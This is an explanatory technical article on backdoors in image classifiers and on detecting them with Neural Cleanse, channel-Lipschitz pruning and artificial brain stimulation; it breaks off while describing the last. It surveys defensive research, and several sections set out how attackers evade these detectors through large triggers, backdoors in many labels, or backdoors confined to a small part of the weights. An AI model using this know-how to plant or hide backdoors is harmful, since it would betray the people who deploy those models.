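# Detecting Backdoors by Trigger Reconstruction and Lipschitz-Based Pruning, and the Adaptive Attacks That Defeat Them

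## Backdoors, triggers and the assumption of abnormal sensitivity

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker places in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or transformation the attacker chooses. On all other inputs the network works as its owner expects. Some authors call it a trojan. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations in deep networks to 2017. In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a programme to develop ways of detecting backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme's test teams eventually built more than 19,000 models, roughly half of them with backdoors.

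One family of detectors assumes that a backdoor leaves a network abnormally sensitive to something small. Neural Cleanse applies this assumption to the input, artificial brain stimulation to single neurons, and channel-Lipschitzness-based pruning to the weights. The assumption is reasonable, but a network can have a backdoor without being abnormally sensitive in this way.

### A sticker on a stop sign

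*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is still the source of the standard example. Its model sorts US traffic signs, photographed from a car, into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger is a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, near the bottom of the sign. The attacker adds pictures of stop signs with this square to the training data and labels them "speed limit", and the network learns this false association along with the true ones.

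"Speed limit" is the target label here, the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs. Two percentages describe how well the attack works. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. With the yellow square as the trigger, clean accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model that Gu and colleagues trained without a backdoor, and the model classified 90.3% of the stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. With a small picture of a flower as the trigger, the attack success rate was 93.7% and clean accuracy was 90.2%, slightly higher than that of the model without a backdoor.

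The success rate should count only inputs from other classes, because if the target class is "speed limit", a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it that is classified as a speed-limit sign doesn't show that the backdoor worked. Guo and colleagues therefore exclude the target class when they compute the rate. Not every paper specifies whether it does this, so small differences between published success rates deserve little weight.

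The effect also carried over from edited images to a real object. Gu and colleagues stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

The buyer of a traffic-sign classifier will normally test it on labelled photographs that the supplier has never seen, and accept it if the accuracy is high enough. None of those photographs shows a stop sign with the yellow square that triggers the backdoor, so the test measures only clean accuracy, which the attacker has taken care to preserve.

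The backdoor in the example left faint traces. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose from 91.0% to 93.3%. But a buyer without an honestly trained copy of the model for comparison cannot tell that 82.9% is low. The traces were even fainter in an experiment on handwritten digits, where the trigger was one bright pixel in the corner of the image. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, and the error on clean digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points.

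More testing won't help if the tester is guessing. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. A tester looking for an unknown trigger faces a similar problem, because the trigger could have any shape or colour and appear anywhere in the picture.

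### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial example

A sticker can also fool a model that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to exploit weaknesses a network already has, so that the network gets it wrong. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports a case that looks just like the one above from the roadside. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign produced the intended wrong class in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

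The adversarial stickers and the backdoor differ in where the weakness came from. For the stickers, the attacker had to compute a pattern that suited the network as it was. For the backdoor, the attacker first picked a pattern, such as a yellow square or a flower, and training then made the network respond to it. Wang, Yao and colleagues add in *Neural Cleanse* that an adversarial change is specific to one image, whereas a single trigger works on arbitrary images.

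That second distinction is less clear than it sounds, because attackers can also compute a single adversarial patch that works on many images of a clean model. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) calls such a patch a "ghost" backdoor but notes two differences. The attacker cannot choose what the patch looks like, and it usually succeeds less often than a trained-in trigger, particularly when the attacker wants one specific wrong answer.

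This makes backdoors harder to detect in practice. If a search turns up a small patch that sends many images to one class, the patch may be a trigger or it may exploit a flaw that the network learned in ordinary training. Reese and colleagues describe false alarms as such a major problem throughout TrojAI that the test teams tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that detectors would find fewer flaws other than planted triggers. They also describe "natural trojans", incorrect shortcuts that a model learns from its data without an attacker's involvement, such as an association between cows and grassy backgrounds. A detector therefore has to show that a model's sensitivity is abnormal, not just that it exists, and that requires something to compare it with.

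### Two attackers and one defender

The weaker of the two attackers can only poison data, by slipping some images into a dataset that someone else then uses for honest training. This is realistic because many public datasets depend on volunteers or on material gathered from the web, and Reese and colleagues note that a developer who needs that much data cannot check every item. Even a model trained in-house can therefore end up with a backdoor.

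The stronger attacker controls the training and supplies the finished model, either as a contractor or by posting it for download. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, call this the supply-chain setting. The attacker may poison the data, change the training objective, or skip training and edit the weights directly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that direct editing gives an attacker more freedom than poisoning does. Retraining by the customer does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US sign model on Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

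The distinction matters for detection because a data poisoner has to accept whatever internal mechanism ordinary training produces, including any visible trace it tends to leave. A supplier can check for that trace before shipping the model and keep adjusting the model until the trace is gone.

In most of this literature, the defender is the customer, who has the finished model with all its weights, some computing power and a few correctly labelled clean inputs. The customer does not know whether the model has a trigger, what it is or which label it would target. One of the main practical differences between detectors is how many clean inputs they need. Wang and colleagues assume a set of labelled samples. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which introduced artificial brain stimulation, requires at least one clean input per label, because some published models come with only a single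 test image for each class. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) needs only the weights.

### Layers, neurons, channels and the Lipschitz constant

Two of the three detectors work inside the network, so some anatomy is necessary. A network computes in layers, each of which takes in the numbers produced by the layer before. A neuron in a layer forms a weighted sum of those numbers, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple non-linear function; the number that comes out is the neuron's activation. For a whole layer *i* this reads

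a_i = φ(w_i · a_(i−1) + b_i),

where a_i is the list of activations, w_i the weights, b_i the constants and φ the non-linear function. A common choice of φ, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Training consists of finding good values for the weights and constants.

Most image networks contain convolutional layers, in which many neurons share one small set of weights, called a filter, and each neuron applies it to a different patch of the picture. The grid of activations from one filter is a channel. One channel might respond to red edges wherever they occur, and another to patches of yellow. The last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign model has 256 channels. Several papers on backdoors call a channel a "neuron", so in those papers disabling a neuron means disabling the whole grid.

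The Lipschitz constant measures how strongly a function can react to its input. For a function g it is the smallest number L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′,

where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. In other words, it is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. The function g(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ has Lipschitz constant 5, because the step (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, changes the output by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and no other step of that length changes it more. The step (0.8, −0.6) also has length 1 and changes the output by nothing at all. The constant records only the worst direction.

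A small trigger with a large effect implies a large Lipschitz constant. If the yellow square moves an image by a distance of 2 and raises the network's score for "speed limit" by 10, the Lipschitz constant of that score is at least 5. A large constant is not enough to detect a backdoor, since adversarial examples show that clean networks also react strongly to small changes. It is more useful to compare one label with the other labels of the same model, or one neuron or channel with its neighbours.

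### The shortcut assumption in three forms

Wang and colleagues describe a classifier as dividing a space into regions, one per label, and a trigger as a "shortcut" from all the other regions into the target label's region. The shortcut assumption is that a backdoor makes the model abnormally sensitive to some small change. It has separate versions for the input, neurons and weights.

In the input version, a small change to the image suffices. Write δ_t for the smallest change that sends images of every other class to label *t*, and |T| for the size of the trigger. Neural Cleanse then relies on a double inequality:

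δ_t ≤ |T| ≪ δ_i for every label *i* that has no backdoor.

The left half of the inequality is nearly a matter of logic. If the yellow square works on every image, it is itself a change that sends them all to the target label, so the smallest such change cannot be larger. The right half assumes that the attacker chose a trigger much smaller than the changes needed to reach a label without a backdoor. Wang and colleagues justify this by the attacker's need to escape notice. Liu and colleagues doubt that justification, because the trigger plays no part in the model's normal operation and nobody knows of it until the attack begins, when a small size may offer little benefit. The left half also depends on the trigger working on all classes. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker could restrict it to some of them, and Reese and colleagues trained many models in which a coloured polygon changes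 how the model classifies one kind of sign but not the others.

The neuron version of the assumption holds that pushing a single neuron's activation into the right range is enough to make the target label's score rise sharply, whatever the image shows. Liu and colleagues argue for this from the way poisoned training works. The training set contains the same pictures with and without the trigger, under different labels. Because the trigger is always the same and is the only difference between the two groups, training should turn it into a strong feature of the target label, represented by one or several neurons. *BadNets* offers some support. It compared average activations in the last convolutional layer and found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present, while the trigger left all the other neurons unaffected. Going from groups of neurons that respond to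 the trigger to a single neuron that can produce the target label requires an extra assumption, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge may fail against more advanced attacks.

The weight version of the assumption can be tested without any inputs. The network has to amplify a small trigger into a large difference at the output, so Zheng and colleagues expect a few channels to have unusually large weights, and hence a high upper bound on their Lipschitz constants, which anyone with the model can calculate. But the amplification need not be concentrated in a few channels. Many channels that each amplify the trigger a little could produce the same total difference, and none of them would stand out in its layer. Channels can also have large weights for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, since one that detects a useful but faint feature of real signs has to amplify it too.

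None of the three versions follows from the definition of a backdoor, which covers only the network's outputs. These are normal without the trigger and chosen by the attacker with it. Gu and colleagues describe the attacker's ideal as a second network that runs beside the first, detects the trigger and overrides the first network's output. An attacker who cannot change the architecture has to encode the second network's function in the weights of the first. Whether that function ends up in one neuron or two hundred depends on the training, which a supplier controls. The trigger can also be a sepia tint over the whole picture, as in some TrojAI models, which is not small in any ordinary sense. The evidence for the shortcut assumption therefore has to be empirical, and it is only as good as the range of attacks tested.

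### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to get past. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker starts work after the defence is completely specified, and can adapt again if the defender changes anything. The idea goes back to Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and conclude that resisting non-adaptive attacks is "necessary but not sufficient".

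Gu and colleagues used the yellow square to show that a backdoor was possible. They had no detector to evade, so they had no reason to prefer a large trigger to a small one, or to stop the network from devoting a few neurons to the trigger. A detector that catches their model can find backdoors that weren't designed to evade it, and may well be useful against a careless attacker. But tests on older attacks, however many, can't show how it would do against an attacker who has read the paper describing it.

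It is also not enough for a defence's inventors to test it with an adaptive attack of their own. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, all of whose inventors had attempted adaptive tests. Those defences were against adversarial examples rather than backdoors, but there is no obvious reason to expect people who build backdoor detectors to be better at breaking their own work.

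Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). The five attacks that appeared most often in the experiments all date from 2021 or earlier, so none can have been designed with channel-Lipschitzness-based pruning in mind, which was published in 2022.

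## Neural Cleanse, a search for abnormally small triggers

Neural Cleanse applies the shortcut assumption to the input. For each label, Wang and colleagues search for the smallest change to the image that makes the model assign that label to images of every other class, and they check whether any of these changes is abnormally small. According to *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), most later methods of trigger reconstruction build on this search, including the one used in artificial brain stimulation.

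### One search per label

A candidate trigger has two parts, a pattern and a mask. The pattern Δ is an image of the same size as the input and gives a colour for every pixel. The mask m gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the pattern's colour replaces the original. Adding the trigger to an image x produces a new image x′:

x′_(i,j,c) = (1 − m_(i,j)) · x_(i,j,c) + m_(i,j) · Δ_(i,j,c)

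Here i and j are the pixel's row and column, and c stands for red, green or blue. Where the mask is 0, the image is unchanged, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. A value of 0.3 gives a blend of 70% image and 30% pattern. For the yellow square on the stop sign, the mask would be 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else, and the pattern would be yellow inside the square.

The mask for a sticker needs only zeros and ones, but Neural Cleanse also allows values in between because it searches by gradient descent, which requires numbers that can change gradually. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each number in the mask and the pattern would affect a score, moves all the numbers slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats.

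The score, called the loss, has two terms. For a label t, the search minimises

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images that the defender has. In the first term, f is the model and ℓ measures how far its output is from a confident prediction of t, so this term falls as more of the altered images end up at t. In the second, |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, which is simply the sum of its values. A solid square of 4×4 pixels has size 16.

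The weight λ sets how strongly the search penalizes large triggers. If λ were zero, the search could cover the whole picture with a speed-limit sign, which any model would label "speed limit". If λ were very large, the mask would shrink to nothing and the model would classify the images as before. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the model still assigns label t to more than 99% of the images. The reconstructed triggers then work about equally well for every label, but some labels require larger triggers than others.

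The L1 norm does not measure how visible a trigger is, because it ignores how much the pattern's colours differ from the image underneath and treats a faint change over a wide area like a strong one over a small area. On a 32×32-pixel image, a mask of 0.02 everywhere has an L1 norm of 20.5, not much more than that of the solid 4×4 square. Gradient descent is also not guaranteed to find the smallest trigger, because it stops at a mask and pattern that no small adjustment improves, even if a much smaller trigger exists elsewhere.

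### Deciding what counts as abnormally small

A model with ten labels yields ten reconstructed triggers. No fixed size separates suspicious triggers from harmless ones, because the normal size depends on the resolution of the images and on how different the classes look. Wang and colleagues therefore compare each label with the others in the same model. They calculate the median trigger size and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. They multiply this deviation by 1.4826, which makes it equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its trigger size from the median, divided by the scaled deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

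Suppose the ten sizes are 15, 78, 82, 85, 88, 90, 92, 95, 97 and 101. The median is 89. The sorted distances from it are 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 11, 12 and 74, and their median is 6.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives a scaled deviation of about 9.64. The label with size 15 lies 74 below the median, so its index is 74 / 9.64, or about 7.7, and Neural Cleanse flags it.

The mean and standard deviation would have given a weaker signal. The size of 15 pulls the mean down to 82.3 and raises the standard deviation to more than 23, so the label would lie less than three standard deviations from the mean. A single extreme value barely changes the median or the median distance, however extreme it is.

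If the 15 were 75 instead, the median would still be 89 and the scaled deviation 9.64, but the index would be only 14 / 9.64, or about 1.45. Neural Cleanse would miss the label, even though its trigger would still be the smallest of the ten. With these other nine labels, Neural Cleanse detects a trigger only if it is smaller than about 70. An attacker can therefore escape detection by making the trigger harder to shrink or the other labels easier to reach.

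*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proves that the statistic also fails completely when there are only two labels. The median of two sizes is their midpoint, so both sizes lie equally far from it and the index is always 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67. A model that sorts medical scans into "healthy" and "diseased" will therefore pass the test whether or not it has a backdoor.

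### Results on six models with backdoors

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models. They made four by poisoning the training data as in *BadNets*, with a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. These four classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and the faces of well-known people (YouTube Face and PubFig). The other two were face recognition models that the inventors of the Trojan Attack had already published. That attack uses a trigger designed to activate chosen neurons strongly. One model had a square trigger and the other a watermark, each covering 7% of the image.

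All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts had one below 2. The results were similar when the defender had only half of the test images instead of the training data.

| Model | Labels | Size of the real trigger | Size of the reconstructed trigger | Overlap of the most activated neurons | Attack success after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 | 0.6% |
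| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 | 0.1% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 | 6.7% |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 | 6.1% |
| Trojan Attack, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 | 3.7% |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 | 0.0% |

The reconstructed triggers were all smaller than the real ones. In the four poisoned models they appeared in the right corner and looked roughly like the white square, with a few pixels missing or in the wrong colour. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for this: the network may not have learned the square's exact shape and colour, and the search removes any pixel that isn't needed to activate the backdoor. In the two Trojan Attack models the reconstructed triggers were elsewhere in the image, looked different from the originals, and were about 11 and 6 times smaller, but they still worked. Neural Cleanse can therefore detect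 a backdoor without recovering the original trigger, although the difference between the two triggers matters for repair.

The method also flagged labels that had no backdoor, one in the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger and 23 in YouTube Face. Chance could account for the 23, since if trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of the 1,283 labels, or 29, would lie more than two standard deviations below the centre. The clean YouTube Face model had none, however, so chance may not be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues do not regard the false flags as a serious problem, because the flagged labels really are easier to reach than the rest and repairing them reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The false flags also do not matter to a customer who only has to decide whether to accept the model, since it did contain a backdoor, but a customer who wants to know the attacker's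 target in YouTube Face is left with 24 candidates.

Searching once per label is slow when there are many labels. On YouTube Face, each search took an average of 14.6 seconds on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours in total, and a full analysis of a Trojan Attack model could take 17 days. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of the labels settles after about ten steps, long before the triggers reach their final size. They therefore stop early and finish the search only for the 100 labels with the smallest triggers and, for comparison, 100 random labels. This cut the time on YouTube Face to 1.3 hours. The index of the target label barely changed (3.92 against 3.91), and the number of false flags fell to nine.

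### Repairing the model with the reconstructed trigger

One way to repair the model is to prune the neurons that respond to the reconstructed trigger. Wang and colleagues rank the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more active they become when this trigger is present, then disable them in that order until it stops working. On GTSRB, disabling about 30% of the neurons reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero and clean accuracy by 5 percentage points. The top 1% of neurons were enough to make the backdoor work, but many lower-ranked neurons could evidently do so without them. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead worked better, bringing the attack success rate below 1% in all four poisoned models with at most 8% of the neurons disabled.

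Pruning failed on the Trojan Attack model with the square. With 30% of the neurons disabled, the reconstructed trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the real one still worked on 87.3%. The two triggers shared few of their most activated neurons, as the table shows, so pruning had removed the wrong ones. A defender without the real trigger would have seen only the 10.1% and might have concluded the model was nearly safe.

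The other method, unlearning, worked on all six models. Wang and colleagues added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of a small set of training images, kept the correct labels, and trained the model on the set once. Afterwards, the real trigger worked on at most 6.7% of images in any model, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. Without the reconstructed trigger, the same training on clean images left attack success rates above 93% in the four poisoned models, but reduced them to 10.9% and zero in the two Trojan Attack models.

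Unlearning did less well in a later comparison, *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023), which stopped every repair once clean accuracy had fallen by 2 points. The defender had between 1% and 5% of the training images, while Wang and colleagues had mostly used 10%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a patch trigger still worked on 10 to 13% of images after the repair. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger pictures, it worked on 62 to 83%. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that the reconstructed trigger, even when small enough to reveal the backdoor, was often too different from the real one for the model to unlearn the right thing.

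### The inventors' own stress tests

Wang and colleagues also tested five ways an attacker might make the search or the comparison harder. One was to use a more complicated trigger, a square in which every pixel had a random colour. Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor in all four datasets.

Larger triggers were harder to detect, as expected from the inequality behind the method. On GTSRB, Wang and colleagues gradually enlarged the white square from 4×4 pixels to 16×16, a quarter of the image. The reconstructed trigger grew with it, and beyond 14×14 pixels, or about 19% of the image, its size could no longer be distinguished from the sizes of the triggers reconstructed for other labels. The limit was 18% on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of labels. A model that tells 1,283 people apart has to rely on finer distinctions, so making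 it classify every face as one particular person takes a large change, and a trigger can be larger before it stops standing out. Their only answer to large triggers is that people are more likely to notice them. This doesn't help with triggers that are large but inconspicuous, which they leave to future work.

An attacker can also put separate backdoors into many labels. In the example above, if four of the ten labels have a trigger of size 15, the index of each is still about 5. With five such labels, the median falls to 52.5, halfway between the two groups, every size lies at least 37.5 away from it, and the index drops to 0.67. On real models, detection fails when a smaller share of labels have backdoors, because the sizes do not fall into two such neat groups. On GTSRB, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors. Neural Cleanse could detect backdoors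 in at most 3 of 10 labels on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face.

In these cases, the search still found the correct trigger for every label with a backdoor, and only the comparison failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender inspect the reconstructed triggers by eye or unlearn all of them. When they unlearned every trigger in a GTSRB model with a backdoor in every label, the average attack success rate fell to 2.8%. A defender could follow the same advice for models with only two labels, where the anomaly index is useless.

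Several triggers for the same label are easier to deal with. Wang and colleagues trained a GTSRB model to respond to any of nine white squares in different positions. One run of the search found only one of them, since a single trigger is enough to minimise the loss. After three rounds of searching and unlearning, none of the nine worked on more than 5% of images.

The last test concerned triggers that work only on images from certain classes. The standard search may never find such a trigger because it looks for a change that works on images from all classes. Wang and colleagues instead ran a separate search for every pair of a source class and a target label, and this detected a backdoor they had planted for one pair on MNIST. MNIST requires only 90 searches, but YouTube Face would require more than 1.6 million, which would take about nine months on one processor at 14.6 seconds each. Wang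 and colleagues mention a scheme that might need far fewer searches, but they did not test it in detail.

### Retests on ordinary patch triggers

The original tests covered only six models with backdoors, three of them small networks of four to eight layers. Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on a much larger collection when they introduced artificial brain stimulation, and the results were worse. On CIFAR-10, with the 19-layer network VGG19, Neural Cleanse detected all the backdoors whose triggers covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those whose triggers covered 6%, and none with larger triggers.

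Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with the original paper, in which they say Neural Cleanse was already less effective above 6%. That is hard to reconcile with the 19% limit that Wang and colleagues measured on traffic signs. The number of labels doesn't easily explain the difference either, because MNIST has ten labels, like CIFAR-10, and its limit was 18%. The networks are a more likely reason, because Liu and colleagues also tested three networks with more layers than the original one on GTSRB, the same traffic-sign dataset. With triggers of about 6% and the full training set, they measured detection rates between 60% and 78%.

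The number of clean images also mattered. In one experiment on CIFAR-10 with triggers of 6%, Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of the backdoors when it had all 50,000 training images and 20% when it had one image per class. With few images, the search can find a small change that works on all of them but would not work on others, so labels without a backdoor also end up with small triggers. Liu and colleagues tried to compensate by changing the settings. On VGG19, the best choice raised detection from 27% to 60%, but the share of clean models that Neural Cleanse correctly passed fell from 100% to 72%.

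Liu and colleagues were presenting a competing detector, so it is worth looking for confirmation elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues were not promoting a detector, and they deliberately tested Neural Cleanse under the conditions it was designed for, with a fixed patch that covers 3.5% of the image and works on all classes. They used four large networks, with 19 to 152 layers, and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and trained one clean and one backdoored model for each of the eight combinations. Neural Cleanse judged both models correctly only for VGG19 on CIFAR-10. It flagged both models in two combinations and missed the backdoor in the other five. Any single verdict is weak evidence because it rests on one model of each kind. But the gap between the clean and the backdoored model also tended to narrow as the networks got deeper, and the reconstructed triggers looked less like the real patch and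 more like the target class.

Lukas and Kerschbaum's results seem to contradict this. In their experiments, Neural Cleanse often failed on the smaller models and succeeded on the larger ones, although it rarely reconstructed the exact trigger in the larger models. However, those larger models classified ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes. More layers may make the search harder, while more labels may make the comparison easier, and neither study varied the two separately.

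Qiu and colleagues still rated Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors they tested. The others were artificial brain stimulation and MNTD, which trains a second network to recognise models with backdoors. Trigger reconstruction has also done better overall than these retests might suggest. Reese and colleagues report that teams in the TrojAI programme used later, more refined searches than the 2019 one and achieved acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. These searches still had trouble when several triggers led to the same label or when the trigger resembled a pattern that occurs in ordinary images, and they needed a lot of computing time and careful tuning.

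### Natural features that act as triggers

When the search goes wrong, it often produces a pattern that resembles a natural feature of the class. Liu and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 model a backdoor with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target label. Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of reconstructing something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of producing a shape that looked like wings. For the label "deer", which had no backdoor, it produced what looked like antlers.

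Wings are a valid solution to the search, since the model may well classify a picture of a frog with wings as an airplane. But if the search for the target label settles on wings, the result is about as large as the natural features of the other labels, and Neural Cleanse misses the backdoor. A clean label may also have a natural feature so compact and distinctive that its reconstructed trigger is abnormally small, which makes the model appear to have a backdoor.

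Such features are common. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives the example of tennis balls in ImageNet, where an attacker can get other pictures classified as "tennis ball" by changing them slightly, without having touched the training data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found counterparts to most types of known backdoor attacks in clean models, including very small patches that resemble planted ones. According to *EX-RAY* (2021), up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the second round of TrojAI had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones, which caused many false alarms.

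Natural triggers are not always larger than planted ones, although the right half of the inequality requires them to be. *EX-RAY* presents a small patch that acts as a trigger in a clean ImageNet model and seems to show the eyes and beak of a junco, a kind of bird. It also points out that attackers can choose large triggers. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that an attacker could choose a rare feature already in the dataset as the trigger, and that without strong assumptions about the data, nothing would distinguish it from any other feature the model has learned. This argument is about training data, but it also limits what a search can establish. A reconstructed trigger shows how the model behaves, and that behaviour may be the same whether an attacker planted the pattern in the training set or it occurred there naturally.

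Whether a natural trigger counts as a false alarm depends on what the defender wants to know. Anyone can exploit a natural trigger, so an operator worried about misclassified traffic signs has reason to repair it regardless of its origin. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* compares natural triggers to ordinary software vulnerabilities, and *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) uses trigger reconstruction to look for them in models that process program code. But a customer deciding whether to trust a supplier needs to know whether somebody planted the trigger, and a test that fails two in five clean models would wrongly implicate honest suppliers.

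EX-RAY tries to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones using the model's internal features. A reconstructed trigger is probably natural if it works through the same features that normally distinguish the target class from the others, and probably planted if it doesn't. *Complex Backdoor Detection* (2022) reports adding this check to artificial brain stimulation in a test on 34 ImageNet models, half of them with backdoors. The number of clean models flagged fell from six to three, the number of backdoors missed fell from five to two, and overall accuracy rose from 68% to 85%. However, an attacker who used a natural feature of the target class as the trigger would evade the check.

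The problem persists in very large models. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applied Neural Cleanse to CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, and obtained triggers with success rates above 99% for both clean and backdoored classes. This is partly because the method adjusts λ until the trigger works. As a result, only the size of the mask can distinguish backdoored classes from clean ones.

### Calibrating the search with a repaired copy

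Lukas and Kerschbaum propose a way to keep the search away from natural features. They point out that Neural Cleanse minimises the same loss as an attacker seeking a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools a clean model on many images. Such perturbations exist for practically every label, so the search often finds one of them instead of the planted trigger. On CIFAR-10 they obtained a false trigger that resembled an airplane, much like the wings that Liu and colleagues had seen four years earlier.

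Their method, calibrated trigger inversion, begins by making a copy of the model and repairing it as a precaution, before anyone knows whether it has a backdoor. The repair consists of further training on a small set of trusted images, which changes the model's internal activations as much as possible while keeping its weights and its clean accuracy close to what they were. The search then looks for a trigger T that sends images to the label t in the original model f but leaves them in their correct class y in the repaired copy f*. It minimises

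ℓ(t, f(x + T)) + ℓ(y, f*(x + T)).

An airplane-shaped pattern should fool both models, because both have learned what airplanes look like, and the second term penalises it for fooling the copy. The yellow rectangle should fool only the original if the repair has worked. The final score depends on how differently the two models respond to the trigger and no longer includes the trigger's size, so the method doesn't need to assume that triggers are small. It assumes instead that the repair removes the backdoor and leaves the natural features alone.

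Lukas and Kerschbaum measure detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen model with a backdoor gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. When the trigger was a picture of an apple covering less than 1% of the image, the calibrated search did better than Neural Cleanse regardless of the number of poisoned images. On ImageNet, it reached an AUC of 0.97 for an attack with a success rate of 97%, but this test used only three models per setting, in three repetitions. On CIFAR-10, it reached 0.76 for an attack that always worked, which means that it still scored the clean model higher in about one in four pairs of a clean and a backdoored model.

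Backdoors were harder to detect when the attacker poisoned fewer images. Poisoning five of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 gave an attack success rate of 69% and a detection AUC of 0.56, hardly better than guessing. With 20 poisoned images, the success rate was 99% and the AUC was 0.80. Lukas and Kerschbaum regard this as a dilemma for the attacker, because the backdoors that are hardest to detect are also the easiest to remove by repair.

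That dilemma applies to an attacker who can only poison data. Lukas and Kerschbaum also designed an adaptive attack for a supplier who controls the training. The attack confines the backdoor to a small part of the model's weights, which breaks the assumption that a light repair will remove it. The trigger still worked on at least 75% of images after the repair, and the calibrated search had an AUC of at most 0.66.

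## Artificial brain stimulation, a test of one neuron at a time

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger using only the image and the label, so it can settle on a pair of wings as easily as on the planted rectangle. Artificial brain stimulation (ABS), which Liu and colleagues published in the same year, first varies the activation of one neuron at a time to find neurons that can push any image towards the same label. It then searches for a trigger that activates such a neuron. The name refers to electrical brain stimulation, a technique dating from the 19th century in which researchers apply a current to selected neurons and observe the effect.

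### One neuron's response curve

ABS runs a clean image through the model and records the activation of every neuron. It then varies one neuron's activation while holding the other neurons in its layer at their recorded values, and computes the remaining layers for each new value. This gives a response curve for each label, which shows how the label's output depends on that one activation.

Liu and colleagues explain the idea with a small model that has two labels, "airplane" and "car", and a layer with two neurons, α and β. On a clean image, α is 20, β is 0, and the output for "car" is 0.1. The trigger raises α to 70 and the output for "car" to 1.2, which is enough to change the classification. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can find the same effect by holding β at 0 and varying α, because the output for "car" peaks sharply when α is around 70. Varying β produces no such peak.

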